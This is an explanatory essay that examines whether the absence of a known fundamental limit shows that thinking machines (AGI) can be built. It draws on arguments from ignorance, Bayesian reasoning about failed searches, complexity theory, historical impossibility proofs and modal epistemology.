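# Does the absence of a known fundamental limit show that thinking machines can be built?

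## The argument and the kinds of limit it involves

A thinking machine is a machine that can learn and perform the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The definition concerns only performance, not consciousness. People have argued about whether anyone could build such a machine since the first electronic computers. A recurring argument on the optimistic side is that engineers can build one because nobody has found a law of physics or a theorem of mathematics that forbids it.

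A prominent version of the argument appeared in *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an article in The Independent by three physicists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urged readers to stop dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, they wrote that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", because no physical law precludes arranging particles so that they compute better than the particles in human brains do. That reason is based on the laws physicists know, but the conclusion also covers undiscovered laws, and the word "achieved" makes it a claim about engineering as well as physics.

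### The argument in five steps

Written out, with nothing skipped, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody knows of a fundamental limit that rules out thinking machines.
2. So no such limit exists.
3. So thinking machines are possible in principle.
4. So thinking machines are achievable, meaning that people could build one with the resources and knowledge they can obtain.
5. So present methods will produce one.

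The opening claim, that no fundamental limit is known, describes the state of knowledge, and it is justified by examining the proposed limits and finding that each one fails. The step from there to "no such limit exists" is the no-known-limit inference. Its strength depends on how likely it is that someone would have found a limit by now if there were one. If no such limit exists, thinking machines are possible in principle, because "possible in principle" means only that no fundamental limit rules them out, even if building one would use up the energy of a galaxy.

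Showing that something is achievable takes further facts, about costs and about what people can find out. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that chemists had every economic reason to turn lead into gold and still cannot do it in any meaningful way. Nothing in nuclear physics forbids it. The last step needs facts about particular methods, since a thing may be achievable by a method other than the one people are using.

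Suppose each of the three uncertain steps (to "no limit exists", to "achievable", to "present methods will do it") has a probability of 0.8, given that everything before it holds. The argument then supports its conclusion with a probability of 0.8³, or about 0.51. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a series of individually plausible steps can leave the conclusion with about even odds. Evidence for the last claim would also support the earlier ones. If present methods did produce a thinking machine, that would establish all the earlier claims, and the inference from no known limit would no longer be needed. An optimist who argues from what AI systems have done is therefore making a different case from one who argues from the absence of a known physical limit.

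Alan Turing distinguished these things more carefully than many who came after him. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well at it, not whether the computers of his day would. He spent most of the rest of the paper trying to rebut nine objections, from the theological to one based on telepathy, which he thought quite strong. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over other people's fallacies. He described two analogies he offered as "recitations tending to produce belief", and thought the only really satisfactory support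 would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

Even if all nine of Turing's answers to objections hold, they show only that nine proposed limits fail. Turing did offer separate support for the later steps of the argument. He estimated that playing the imitation game well would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, compared with estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Sixty programmers each writing a thousand digits a day could fill that store in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. The estimates are rough and the method was barely tried, but estimates of storage and labour are at least the right kind of support for a claim about the resources a thinking machine would need.

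Seventy-four years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, complained that AI research had lost the distinction. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation. They object that the field has taken this theoretical possibility to imply that building human-level thought is practically feasible, and now presents it as inevitable and near. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They also offer a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the proof, but their complaint does not depend on it.

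It is harder to say whether the whole field makes this mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, openly assumes that AI ability will not stop at the human level. It defends the assumption with three claims and points to specific tasks on which AI has already exceeded human ability. Some people who accept that thinking machines are possible in principle are scathing about the field's approach. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, the physicist David Deutsch argues from the physics of computation that such machines are possible, but denies that the field had made any progress towards them.

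The sharpest current dispute is over the last step, whether current methods are enough. AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on the future of AI, defines "current methods" as already known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and concedes that this is imprecise. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, from 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says he is "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in the same article that scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve with more data and computing power, are empirical observations, not properties of the universe. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, also from 2026, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that scaling up language models alone will not reach human level. The article itself concludes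 that the belief that scaling will soon stop working has little hard evidence behind it and is "just a hunch". On that account, neither those extrapolating the trend nor those betting against it have a proof.

### Limits on every machine, on one method, and on a budget

Much of the confusion comes from the word "limit", which covers at least three things.

A fundamental limit is a fact of logic, mathematics or physics that no machine can get around. The standard example is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which no signal can exceed. A radio command to a rover on Mars therefore takes about three minutes to arrive even when the planets are at their closest, and no future engineering can shorten that delay.

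A methodological limit holds for one family of methods and may not hold for another. Greek geometers wanted to cut any angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and compasses. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no general construction exists. Each step with these tools solves an equation of at most the second degree, so they can construct only lengths obtained from whole numbers by ordinary arithmetic and repeated square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a root of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0 and can't be obtained this way. The proof settles the question for an unmarked ruler and compasses, but Archimedes had trisected angles long before by putting two marks on the ruler.

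A resource limit comes from the time, energy, hardware or data available. A rocket, for example, has to carry its own energy, and the speed it can gain is v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass with fuel and m₁ the mass without. Good chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about eight and a half times as much full as empty, and every further 4.4 kilometres a second multiplies that ratio by 2.7. The fuel required soon limits how fast a chemical rocket can go, even though no law of physics sets a top speed anywhere near what these rockets reach today.

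A fundamental limit on thinking machines would make the argument fail at its second step. A resource limit would leave them possible in principle but impractical to build. A methodological limit would affect only the claim about present methods. Other methods might still succeed, just as a marked ruler and compass can trisect angles that an unmarked straightedge and compass cannot.

People confuse the three kinds of limit in both directions. Turing's opponents mistook a resource limit for a fundamental one when they listed things no machine would ever do. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, and that many of those machines' shortcomings came from their tiny storage. He wrote that complaining that a machine cannot behave in varied ways is just complaining that it cannot store much. Until shortly before 1950, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare.

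A more recent case involves a methodological limit. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system and no known type of mathematical model fits such systems. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) points out that this argument also needs the premise that no types of model exist besides those now known. Without that premise, he argues, the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. The book's inference from "no known method" to "no possible method" is the reverse of the no-known-limit inference, and it needs the same kind of extra support.

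Sometimes nobody knows which kind of limit applies, or whether there is one. For example, AI systems are good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether this unevenness is a fundamental theoretical property or an artefact of measuring machines against people.

### How statistical learning works

Nearly all the methods that the last step relies on are forms of statistical learning, in which the builder adjusts a system's parameters until it fits data or earns reward. Builders used to write a system's rules by hand instead. Transformer recounts that in the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words.

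Suppose a system estimates the price of a flat from its floor area. The builder starts with flats whose area and price are both on record, and with the formula price = w × area, where w is an adjustable number called a parameter. A loss measures how wrong the formula is, for instance as the square of the gap between estimate and price. If a flat of 50 square metres sold for 150 thousand euros, then w = 2 gives an estimate of 100 thousand, so the gap in thousands is 50 and the loss is 2,500. With w = 2.1, the estimate is 105 thousand and the loss drops to 2,025. The training procedure therefore increases w slightly, and it keeps making small changes like this, over many flats, until the loss stops falling.

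In symbols, with N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a formula f with parameters θ, and a loss ℓ, training looks for a θ that makes

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small. It does so by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. A neural network is a formula of this kind built from layers of simple connected units, and its parameters set the strengths of the connections.

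A low loss on the examples proves little, because a system that merely stored the list of past sales would score perfectly on that list but could not estimate the price of a flat that wasn't on it. Builders therefore hold some examples back and measure the loss on those. If future cases come from the same source as the examples (the training distribution), the score on the held-back cases is a fair estimate of the score on future ones. If they come from somewhere else, such as another city, it may not be. Infinitely many formulas also pass through the same data points but differ between them. Which formula a method produces depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit equally well, such as smooth curves over jagged ones.

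A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Any text can supply training examples because it contains the word that actually came next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The model generates text by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and their developers train them on text from across the internet and on digitised books.

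It is harder to make sure that test cases are new to a language model, because so much is already in its training text. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes language models that gave the stock answer to the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, even when the puzzle had been changed so that this answer was wrong. It says developers patched such failures one prompt at a time. After a patch, success on that prompt is no longer evidence of how the model handles new cases.

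Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it right answers to copy. The system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. Turing outlined this method for his child machine but noted that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who received a blow for every wrong guess would take many blows to learn a poem. Turing therefore proposed also giving the machine a language in which the teacher could instruct it. Developers now do something similar when they start with a language model, which has already learned a great deal from text, and reward it for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Rewarding results lets the system discover behaviour that no person has shown it.

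### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and the worst case

Learning can also fail when data are plentiful and follow a simple rule. Turing set up a small programme on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, but gave no proof that this couldn't be done. Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to prove such claims.

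Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size n of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the number stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³, up to a constant factor. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but every method needs a number of steps that grows too fast to be practical. Theorists usually draw the line at polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. An example is whether a set of lectures fits into a set of rooms without clashes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP,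 in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class.

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve NP-hard problems, so they treat these problems as intractable. This belief rests on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. Researchers may be making progress on related questions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November that AI systems had helped to produce proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, which group families of polynomials by how hard they are to compute. Such a separation would not by itself settle whether P ≠ NP.

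Intractability affects whether thinking machines are achievable in practice, but not whether they are possible in principle, because an intractable problem can still be solved given unlimited time. It also applies to brains. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* argues that every cognitive system, natural or artificial, has limited resources for computation, so a plausible theory of the mind cannot assume that the mind performs a computation for which no efficient procedure exists.

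NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some methods may still do well on nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 William Cook and his colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points from a chip-making problem and proved that no shorter one exists. The hard instances may be ones that nobody needs to solve, and a proof of NP-hardness does not show whether they are.

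## From "no limit is known" to "there is no limit"

The no-known-limit inference is an argument from ignorance, because it draws a conclusion about the world from a failure to find something. Logic textbooks list such arguments as fallacies, and a common example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares this with an argument most people accept, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Medicine relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

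### When an argument from ignorance is sound

The drug argument relies on a premise that people usually leave unspoken. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, adds it, and the full argument then has three steps:

1. Nobody has reliable evidence for a certain claim.
2. If the claim were true, people could reasonably expect to have some.
3. So the claim is false.

The conclusion is provisional, since new evidence may turn up. The second premise is plausible because large trials would probably show a drug's serious side effects if it had any. The ghost argument depends on the premise that if there were no ghosts, somebody would have proved it, which hardly anyone believes. The argument about thinking machines depends on the premise that if a fundamental limit existed, somebody would have found it by now.

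Hinton also separates this kind of reasoning from two other things called arguments from ignorance. The first is a debating tactic John Locke described in 1690, in which a speaker demands that his opponent either accept his proof or produce a better one. "Name the law of physics that forbids it" can work in the same way. An opponent who can't name one may lose the debate, but the probability that a limit exists depends on how well people have looked for it. The second is prudence. Someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should handle it as if it were, but that is no reason to believe it is loaded. Similarly, a government may have good reason to prepare for thinking machines while doubting that they are possible.

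### How much a failed search is worth

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that, contrary to the common saying, absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence when somebody has looked. If a bear visiting a cabin would probably leave tracks in the snow, then finding no tracks makes a visit less likely, as long as the observer wasn't already certain and takes everything else she knows into account. If she knows that a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the clean snow is no evidence against a visit. Seeing no tracks is also no evidence if she never looks, because she would see none whether or not a bear had come.

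Stephens's argument gives the direction in which belief should move, but not how far. The distance depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that someone would have found a limit by now if there were one. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that no fundamental limit exists. Assume also that there are no false discoveries, so that if no limit exists, nobody convinces the field that one does. A search can then come up empty in two ways. There may be no limit, which has probability p, or there may be a limit that the search missed, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that no limit exists, given that nobody has found one, is therefore

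P(no limit | none found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Take p = 0.5, so that the two possibilities start out even. With d = 0.1, the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53, and the failed search has changed almost nothing. With d = 0.5 it is about 0.67, and with d = 0.9 about 0.91. Other starting points give these values:

| Prior probability of no limit | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
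| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The figure 0.91 appears twice, once for somebody who starts undecided and searches thoroughly, and once for somebody who was already 90 per cent sure and hardly searches at all. The inference from no known limit to no limit adds much confidence only in the first case. A failed search multiplies the odds in favour of "no limit" by 1/(1 − d), which is about 1.1 when d is 0.1 and 10 when d is 0.9.

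The formula is a special case of the one Hahn and colleagues use for drug tests, which also allows for false alarms. If the field had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a limit when none existed, the result for p = 0.5 and d = 0.5 would fall from 0.67 to 0.64. So the assumption of no false alarms matters much less than the value of d.

### How people judge such arguments

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed this treatment of the fallacy and tested whether people reason in line with it. Their participants judged arguments in short dialogues, some about whether a drug had side effects. Participants found positive evidence more convincing than negative, fifty tests more convincing than one, and the conclusion more acceptable when a character in the dialogue already leaned towards it. All three results fit the Bayesian account, but they came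 from a single experiment with only two topics.

Hahn and colleagues therefore ran it again with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, among them cloning and the privatisation of public transport. This time they varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of tests. In one dialogue, the evidence came either from a non-governmental research body or from television interviews with passers-by. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable ones 3.21. The other two effects were real but small. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while ratings averaged 4.47 when prior belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker.

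A critic could reply that the real fallacy is the ghost argument, in which a lack of evidence against something becomes a reason to believe in it. In a further experiment that included this form, 72 students rated arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36, well above zero. In the library catalogue case, students rated the ghost form higher than the drug form. They gave 6.16 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not say it is missing, and only 4.0 to the argument that it is missing because the catalogue does not say it is there.

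People can put the no-known-limit inference about thinking machines in either form. "Nobody has shown that a limit exists, so there is none" has the form of the drug argument, and "Nobody has shown that thinking machines are impossible, so they are possible" has the form of the ghost argument. Both rest on the same evidence, so the wording can't determine whether the inference is good. The experiments measured what people find persuasive, mostly among students at one university, and a persuasive argument can still be wrong. But they do suggest that people already adjust for the quality of a search when they have some idea of it, and few people have any idea how thorough the search for limits on thinking machines has been.

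### Epistemic closure

Philosophers call a body of knowledge epistemically closed when it is complete on some question, so that any claim on that question that it leaves out is false. A railway timetable is closed with respect to stops, so if it does not list Hatfield for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train does not stop there. Aristotle's surviving works are not closed, because some of his writings are lost and he may have discussed topics there that the surviving works do not mention.

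Closure also comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and hearing that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this is no evidence that he is coming. The evidence gets stronger as more people reply, and it settles the matter once everyone has. Hinton would not call an inference from complete information an argument from ignorance. Someone who sees that Poland isn't on the full list of World Cup winners is not ignorant of anything and can simply deduce that Poland has never won. On his view, the argument from ignorance only imitates that deduction, since some of the evidence is always missing.

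An expert's silence can also be informative. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students an application to study mathematics, with a reference that called the applicant punctual and smartly dressed. When the reference came from his mathematics teacher, the students' opinion of him fell, because a teacher who had anything good to say about his mathematics would have said it. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. In the model that Harris and colleagues use, a query can return evidence for a claim, evidence against it, or nothing. Getting nothing counts against the claim only if that result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true.

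What people can infer from silence also depends on the motives of the person who is silent. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 people what to conclude when a politician ignores a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had not worked, because a politician would have liked to say yes. They were more confident of this when the politician was the finance minister and when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. Young and colleagues contrast this with Bertrand Russell's hypothetical china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to see. People would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so they can't infer from the lack of evidence whether it exists.

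The absence of a known limit on thinking machines is some evidence that there is none, but it is not conclusive. Sceptics about AI include able mathematicians and computer scientists, and they would gladly publish a proof that thinking machines are impossible. They have not produced one that the field accepts, which is some evidence that no easily found proof exists. But nobody has a complete list of limits, and proving one may require mathematics that nobody has yet developed.

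### How likely is it that someone would have found a limit?

The history of mathematics suggests what has to happen before people can find a limit. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano published general methods for solving equations of the third and fourth degree. Like the quadratic formula, they use only arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians then looked for a similar formula for the general fifth-degree equation. Paolo Ruffini published an incomplete proof in 1799 that none exists, and Niels Henrik Abel gave a full proof in 1824, 279 years after Cardano's book.

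Évariste Galois explained the result a few years later by looking at how an equation's solutions can change places. Each root that a formula takes breaks some of the symmetry between the solutions, and the formula has to break all of it to tell them apart. With up to four solutions, taking a series of roots can do this. Five solutions can change places in 120 ways, and 60 of these form a group that no series of roots can break up. Some equations of the fifth degree, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, therefore have no solution that can be written using roots. A computer can still calculate the one real solution, about 1.167, to as many digits as anyone wants, so this is a methodological limit. It stayed hidden for so long partly because most people working on the quintic were looking for a formula and few were trying to prove that none existed.

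The halting problem is a fundamental limit. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had hoped in the seventeenth century for a mechanical way of settling disputes by calculation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any statement in a standard system of logic, whether it is valid. Nobody could prove that no such procedure existed until somebody defined what a procedure was. Turing did that in 1936, with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and the proof came in the same paper. (Alonzo Church reached the same result independently that year, with a different definition.)

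In the modern version of Turing's argument, suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H answers that it won't, and runs forever if H answers that it will. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The halting problem does not rule out thinking machines, because nobody has shown that people can decide every such case either. But no one could have proved a result like this for about 250 years after Leibniz, and two people had done so eight years after Hilbert and Ackermann posed an exact question.

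"The range of intellectual tasks that people can perform" is too imprecise to use in a proof. Anyone who wants to prove that no machine can perform them has to replace the phrase with a mathematical condition, and critics can then deny that the condition captures what people do, as they have with the definition of "human-like" in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. If a limit of this kind exists, it seems unlikely that anyone would have found it by now. A limit that followed from the physics of ordinary matter at ordinary temperatures seems more likely to have been found, because physicists have tested that physics long and thoroughly. Brains also already carry out intellectual tasks within that physics.

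So d is an average over different kinds of limit. Suppose that p is 0.5, and that the other 0.5 is split evenly between limits that people would have found with probability 0.9 and limits that they would have found with probability 0.1. Then the average d is 0.5, and finding no limit raises the probability that none exists to 0.67. The probability of an easy-to-find limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.03, but the probability of a hard-to-find limit rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because the search would probably have missed it.

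The length of a search is a poor measure of its thoroughness, but it can serve as a substitute. If a limit exists, people have the same chance of finding it every year, and the average wait is T years, then the probability of finding it within t years is d = 1 − e^(−t/T). Suppose the search began with Turing's paper in 1936, ninety years ago. Then d is about 0.95 for an average wait of 30 years and about 0.30 for one of 250 years. With even starting odds, the probability that no limit exists would be about 0.95 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. Nobody knows which average wait to assume. If the search requires an exact definition first, most of those ninety years may not count.

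### Supposed limits that fell

Optimists have their own examples, in which confident claims of impossibility turned out to be wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers might learn the sizes, distances and movements of the stars but could never find out what they were made of. He assumed that chemical analysis required a sample. By 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had worked out that each element emits and absorbs light at its own particular wavelengths, and Kirchhoff had identified sodium in the Sun's atmosphere from dark lines in its spectrum. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of those lines in 1814, so the evidence was already in print when Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew how to interpret it.

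The astronomer Simon Newcomb was one of the best-known sceptics about flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can carry the extra load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Builders could also change the design instead of enlarging it in proportion. Newcomb overstated a real constraint on one way of building aircraft.

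Counting such cases is a poor way to estimate how often claimed limits fail or how often real ones stay hidden. Comte and Newcomb are famous because they were wrong, and people who correctly said that something could not be done rarely get into the anecdotes. The quintic and the halting problem count as known limits because somebody eventually found the proofs. A list of known limits leaves out the ones nobody has found, which are the cases that d depends on, so its detection rate is 100 per cent whatever the true rate is.

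There is also no natural way to decide which cases belong on the lists. A limit on formulas for equations, a claim about evidence from distant stars and an estimate of wing loading have little in common with each other or with a limit on thinking. The cases show that people have overlooked real limits for centuries and confidently announced false ones, but not how often either happens.

### Why finding no contradiction is not enough

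Others defend the inference without appealing to history, arguing that a thinking machine must be possible because the idea involves no contradiction. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen attacked this kind of reasoning in "Modal Epistemology", a 1998 paper on how anyone can know what is possible. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* explains his comparison with a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable but isn't meant to mark every one, so an unmarked island may still be uninhabitable. Similarly, logic rules out some things, but what it doesn't rule out may be impossible for other reasons. A prime number that is also a prime minister contradicts no rule of formal logic, but there could not be one. Van Inwagen concludes, as *Pseudo-possibility* (2006) quotes him, that "there is no such thing as logical possibility", at least not as a real kind of possibility.

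Van Inwagen drew on John Seddon's earlier paper "Logical Possibility" (1972). *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) sets out Seddon's two main examples. A floating iron bar seems easy to imagine, but making one would require lowering the iron's density by changing its atoms or how they are packed. After a change that large, it would no longer be iron. A carnivorous rabbit would need different teeth, a different gut and a much lower birth rate, and in the end it would not be a rabbit. The features of things depend on each other, so we can alter them much less than imagination suggests.

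The iron example needs to specify the liquid. A solid iron bar sinks in water but floats on mercury, which is nearly twice as dense as iron. The same need for an exact statement delayed the proofs about the quintic and the halting problem.

Seddon's most useful point for thinking machines is about subjects where theory is undeveloped. A well-developed theory of iron rules out a great deal. When a theory is too undeveloped to rule something out, people are ignorant of whether it is possible, and their ignorance doesn't make it any more possible. No theory of intelligence is nearly as detailed as the theory of metals. Present theories of intelligence rule out very little, so their failure to rule out a thinking machine is weak evidence that one can be built.

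Van Inwagen accepted that people know some everyday claims about possibility, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He doubted claims remote from ordinary experience, such as that a thick sheet of iron could be transparent to visible light. Someone might picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass, but the same picture would fit a hoax equally well. Imagining transparent iron itself would require the kind of detail that condensed-matter physicists use. Similarly, a film in which a robot chats like a person is easy to imagine, but it doesn't show whether anything could go on inside the robot that would produce the conversation.

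This argument uses a standard from Stephen Yablo, who held in 1993 that conceiving of something supports the claim that it is possible only if a person imagines a whole world in which it is true. Van Inwagen argued that nobody can do this in enough detail for remote cases. Hawke (2011), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, defends van Inwagen by developing Yablo's account into what he calls the "safe explanation" theory.

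In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri argue that van Inwagen relied on a weak theory, Yablo's account of possibility. That account treats "p is possible" as equivalent to "there is a possible world in which p is true", where a possible world settles every question. They point out that nobody has established that there are such worlds, just as nobody has established that time consists of instants with no duration. Even if the equivalence holds, they see no reason why people should have to know about worlds before possibilities rather than the other way round.

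Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri prefer Timothy Williamson's account of how we know what is possible. In this account, a person supposes that p is true and works out what would follow, using what she knows about the world. If she keeps failing to reach a contradiction, and does not attribute the failure to a defect in her search, she may conclude that p is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri consider several ways of rebuilding van Inwagen's scepticism on this basis. They reject the idea that evolution made human judgement reliable only for everyday matters, because the same reasoning would cast doubt on arithmetic with large primes. But they find support for a weaker thesis that is still strong enough to support van Inwagen's lesson about method.

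Williamson's condition about defects in the search again makes the detection probability matter, because a person who could easily have missed a contradiction learns little from not finding one. The two sides of the philosophical dispute disagree about how to describe knowledge of possibility, but they agree that a brief, shallow search does not establish that something is possible.

All these philosophers are discussing metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could have been in the widest sense, perhaps even with different laws of nature. Physical possibility is narrower because it holds the actual laws fixed. Anything physically possible is also metaphysically possible, so someone who can't tell whether a thing is metaphysically possible can't know that it is physically possible either. Scepticism about physical possibility is easier to answer, though, because physicists can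 check a proposal against tested laws and compare it with things that already exist. Van Inwagen himself accepted inferences from what is actual to what is possible, and from established facts about how the world is put together. Whether his doubts apply to thinking machines depends on whether such machines are more like a table moved two feet or more like transparent iron. Evidence about brains and computers might settle that question, which imagination can't.

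### From "no route is known" to "no route exists"

Sceptics make the same kind of inference in the opposite direction when they argue that nobody knows how to build a thinking machine, so nobody ever will. Comte reasoned this way about the stars, and so do Landgrebe and Smith in their book on AGI. The same formula applies with the roles exchanged, and the argument now depends on r, the chance that people would have found a route by now if there were one.

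Sometimes r is high and the inference is good. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, or for trisecting the angle, doubling the cube or squaring the circle. Nobody had yet proved that any of the geometrical constructions was impossible with ruler and compasses, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. The last of the geometrical proofs, for squaring the circle, came in 1882. The Academy was right about all four problems. Centuries of failed attempts, going back to ancient Greece for the geometry, were already good evidence that they were impossible.

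Stephens's condition that people must use all their evidence applies to optimists and sceptics alike, so a fair assessment of thinking machines has to count both the failure to prove a limit and the failure to build a machine. Suppose nobody has yet done either, and let r be the chance that somebody would have built a thinking machine by now if no limit existed. The chance of both failures is 1 − d if there is a limit and 1 − r if there is not. Together, the failures therefore multiply the odds in favour of "no limit" by (1 − r)/(1 − d).

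With even starting odds, d = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the probability that no limit exists is 0.62, a little below the 0.67 that follows from the failed search for a limit alone. With d = 0.1 and r = 0.4 it drops to 0.40, so the two failures together are weak evidence that a limit exists. When d and r are equal, the probability does not change. An optimist who thinks the serious attempt to build such machines has only just begun will set r close to zero. A sceptic can reply that the serious attempt to prove a limit has hardly begun either, which would make d small as well.

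## Brains and universal computation as positive evidence

The two most important positive reasons to believe that thinking machines are possible come from the existence of brains and from the theory of computation. People who hold this belief therefore don't have to rely on the failure to find a limit.

### The brain as an existence proof

Brains are physical objects that obey the same laws as all other matter, and they perform every intellectual task that people can perform. So the laws of physics permit matter that performs those tasks. This is an inference from what is actual to what is possible, which even van Inwagen accepted.

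The strength of this argument doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone has searched for limits. Suppose someone who has not yet considered brains assigns a probability of 0.5 to no fundamental limit, 0.4 to a limit that stops any arrangement of matter from thinking, and 0.1 to a limit that stops only arrangements people have put together. The existence of brains rules out the second possibility, so the probability of no limit rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. For a search that found no limit to raise the probability as much, it would need to have had a 0.8 chance of finding a limit if one existed. These figures are invented, but they show how one example can be stronger evidence than a long search.

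A dualist, who holds that the mind is separate from the body, can deny that brains think unaided. But the most determined recent sceptics, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), describe their position in *Why machines will still not rule the world* as a form of strict materialism and never suggest that intelligence involves anything non-physical.

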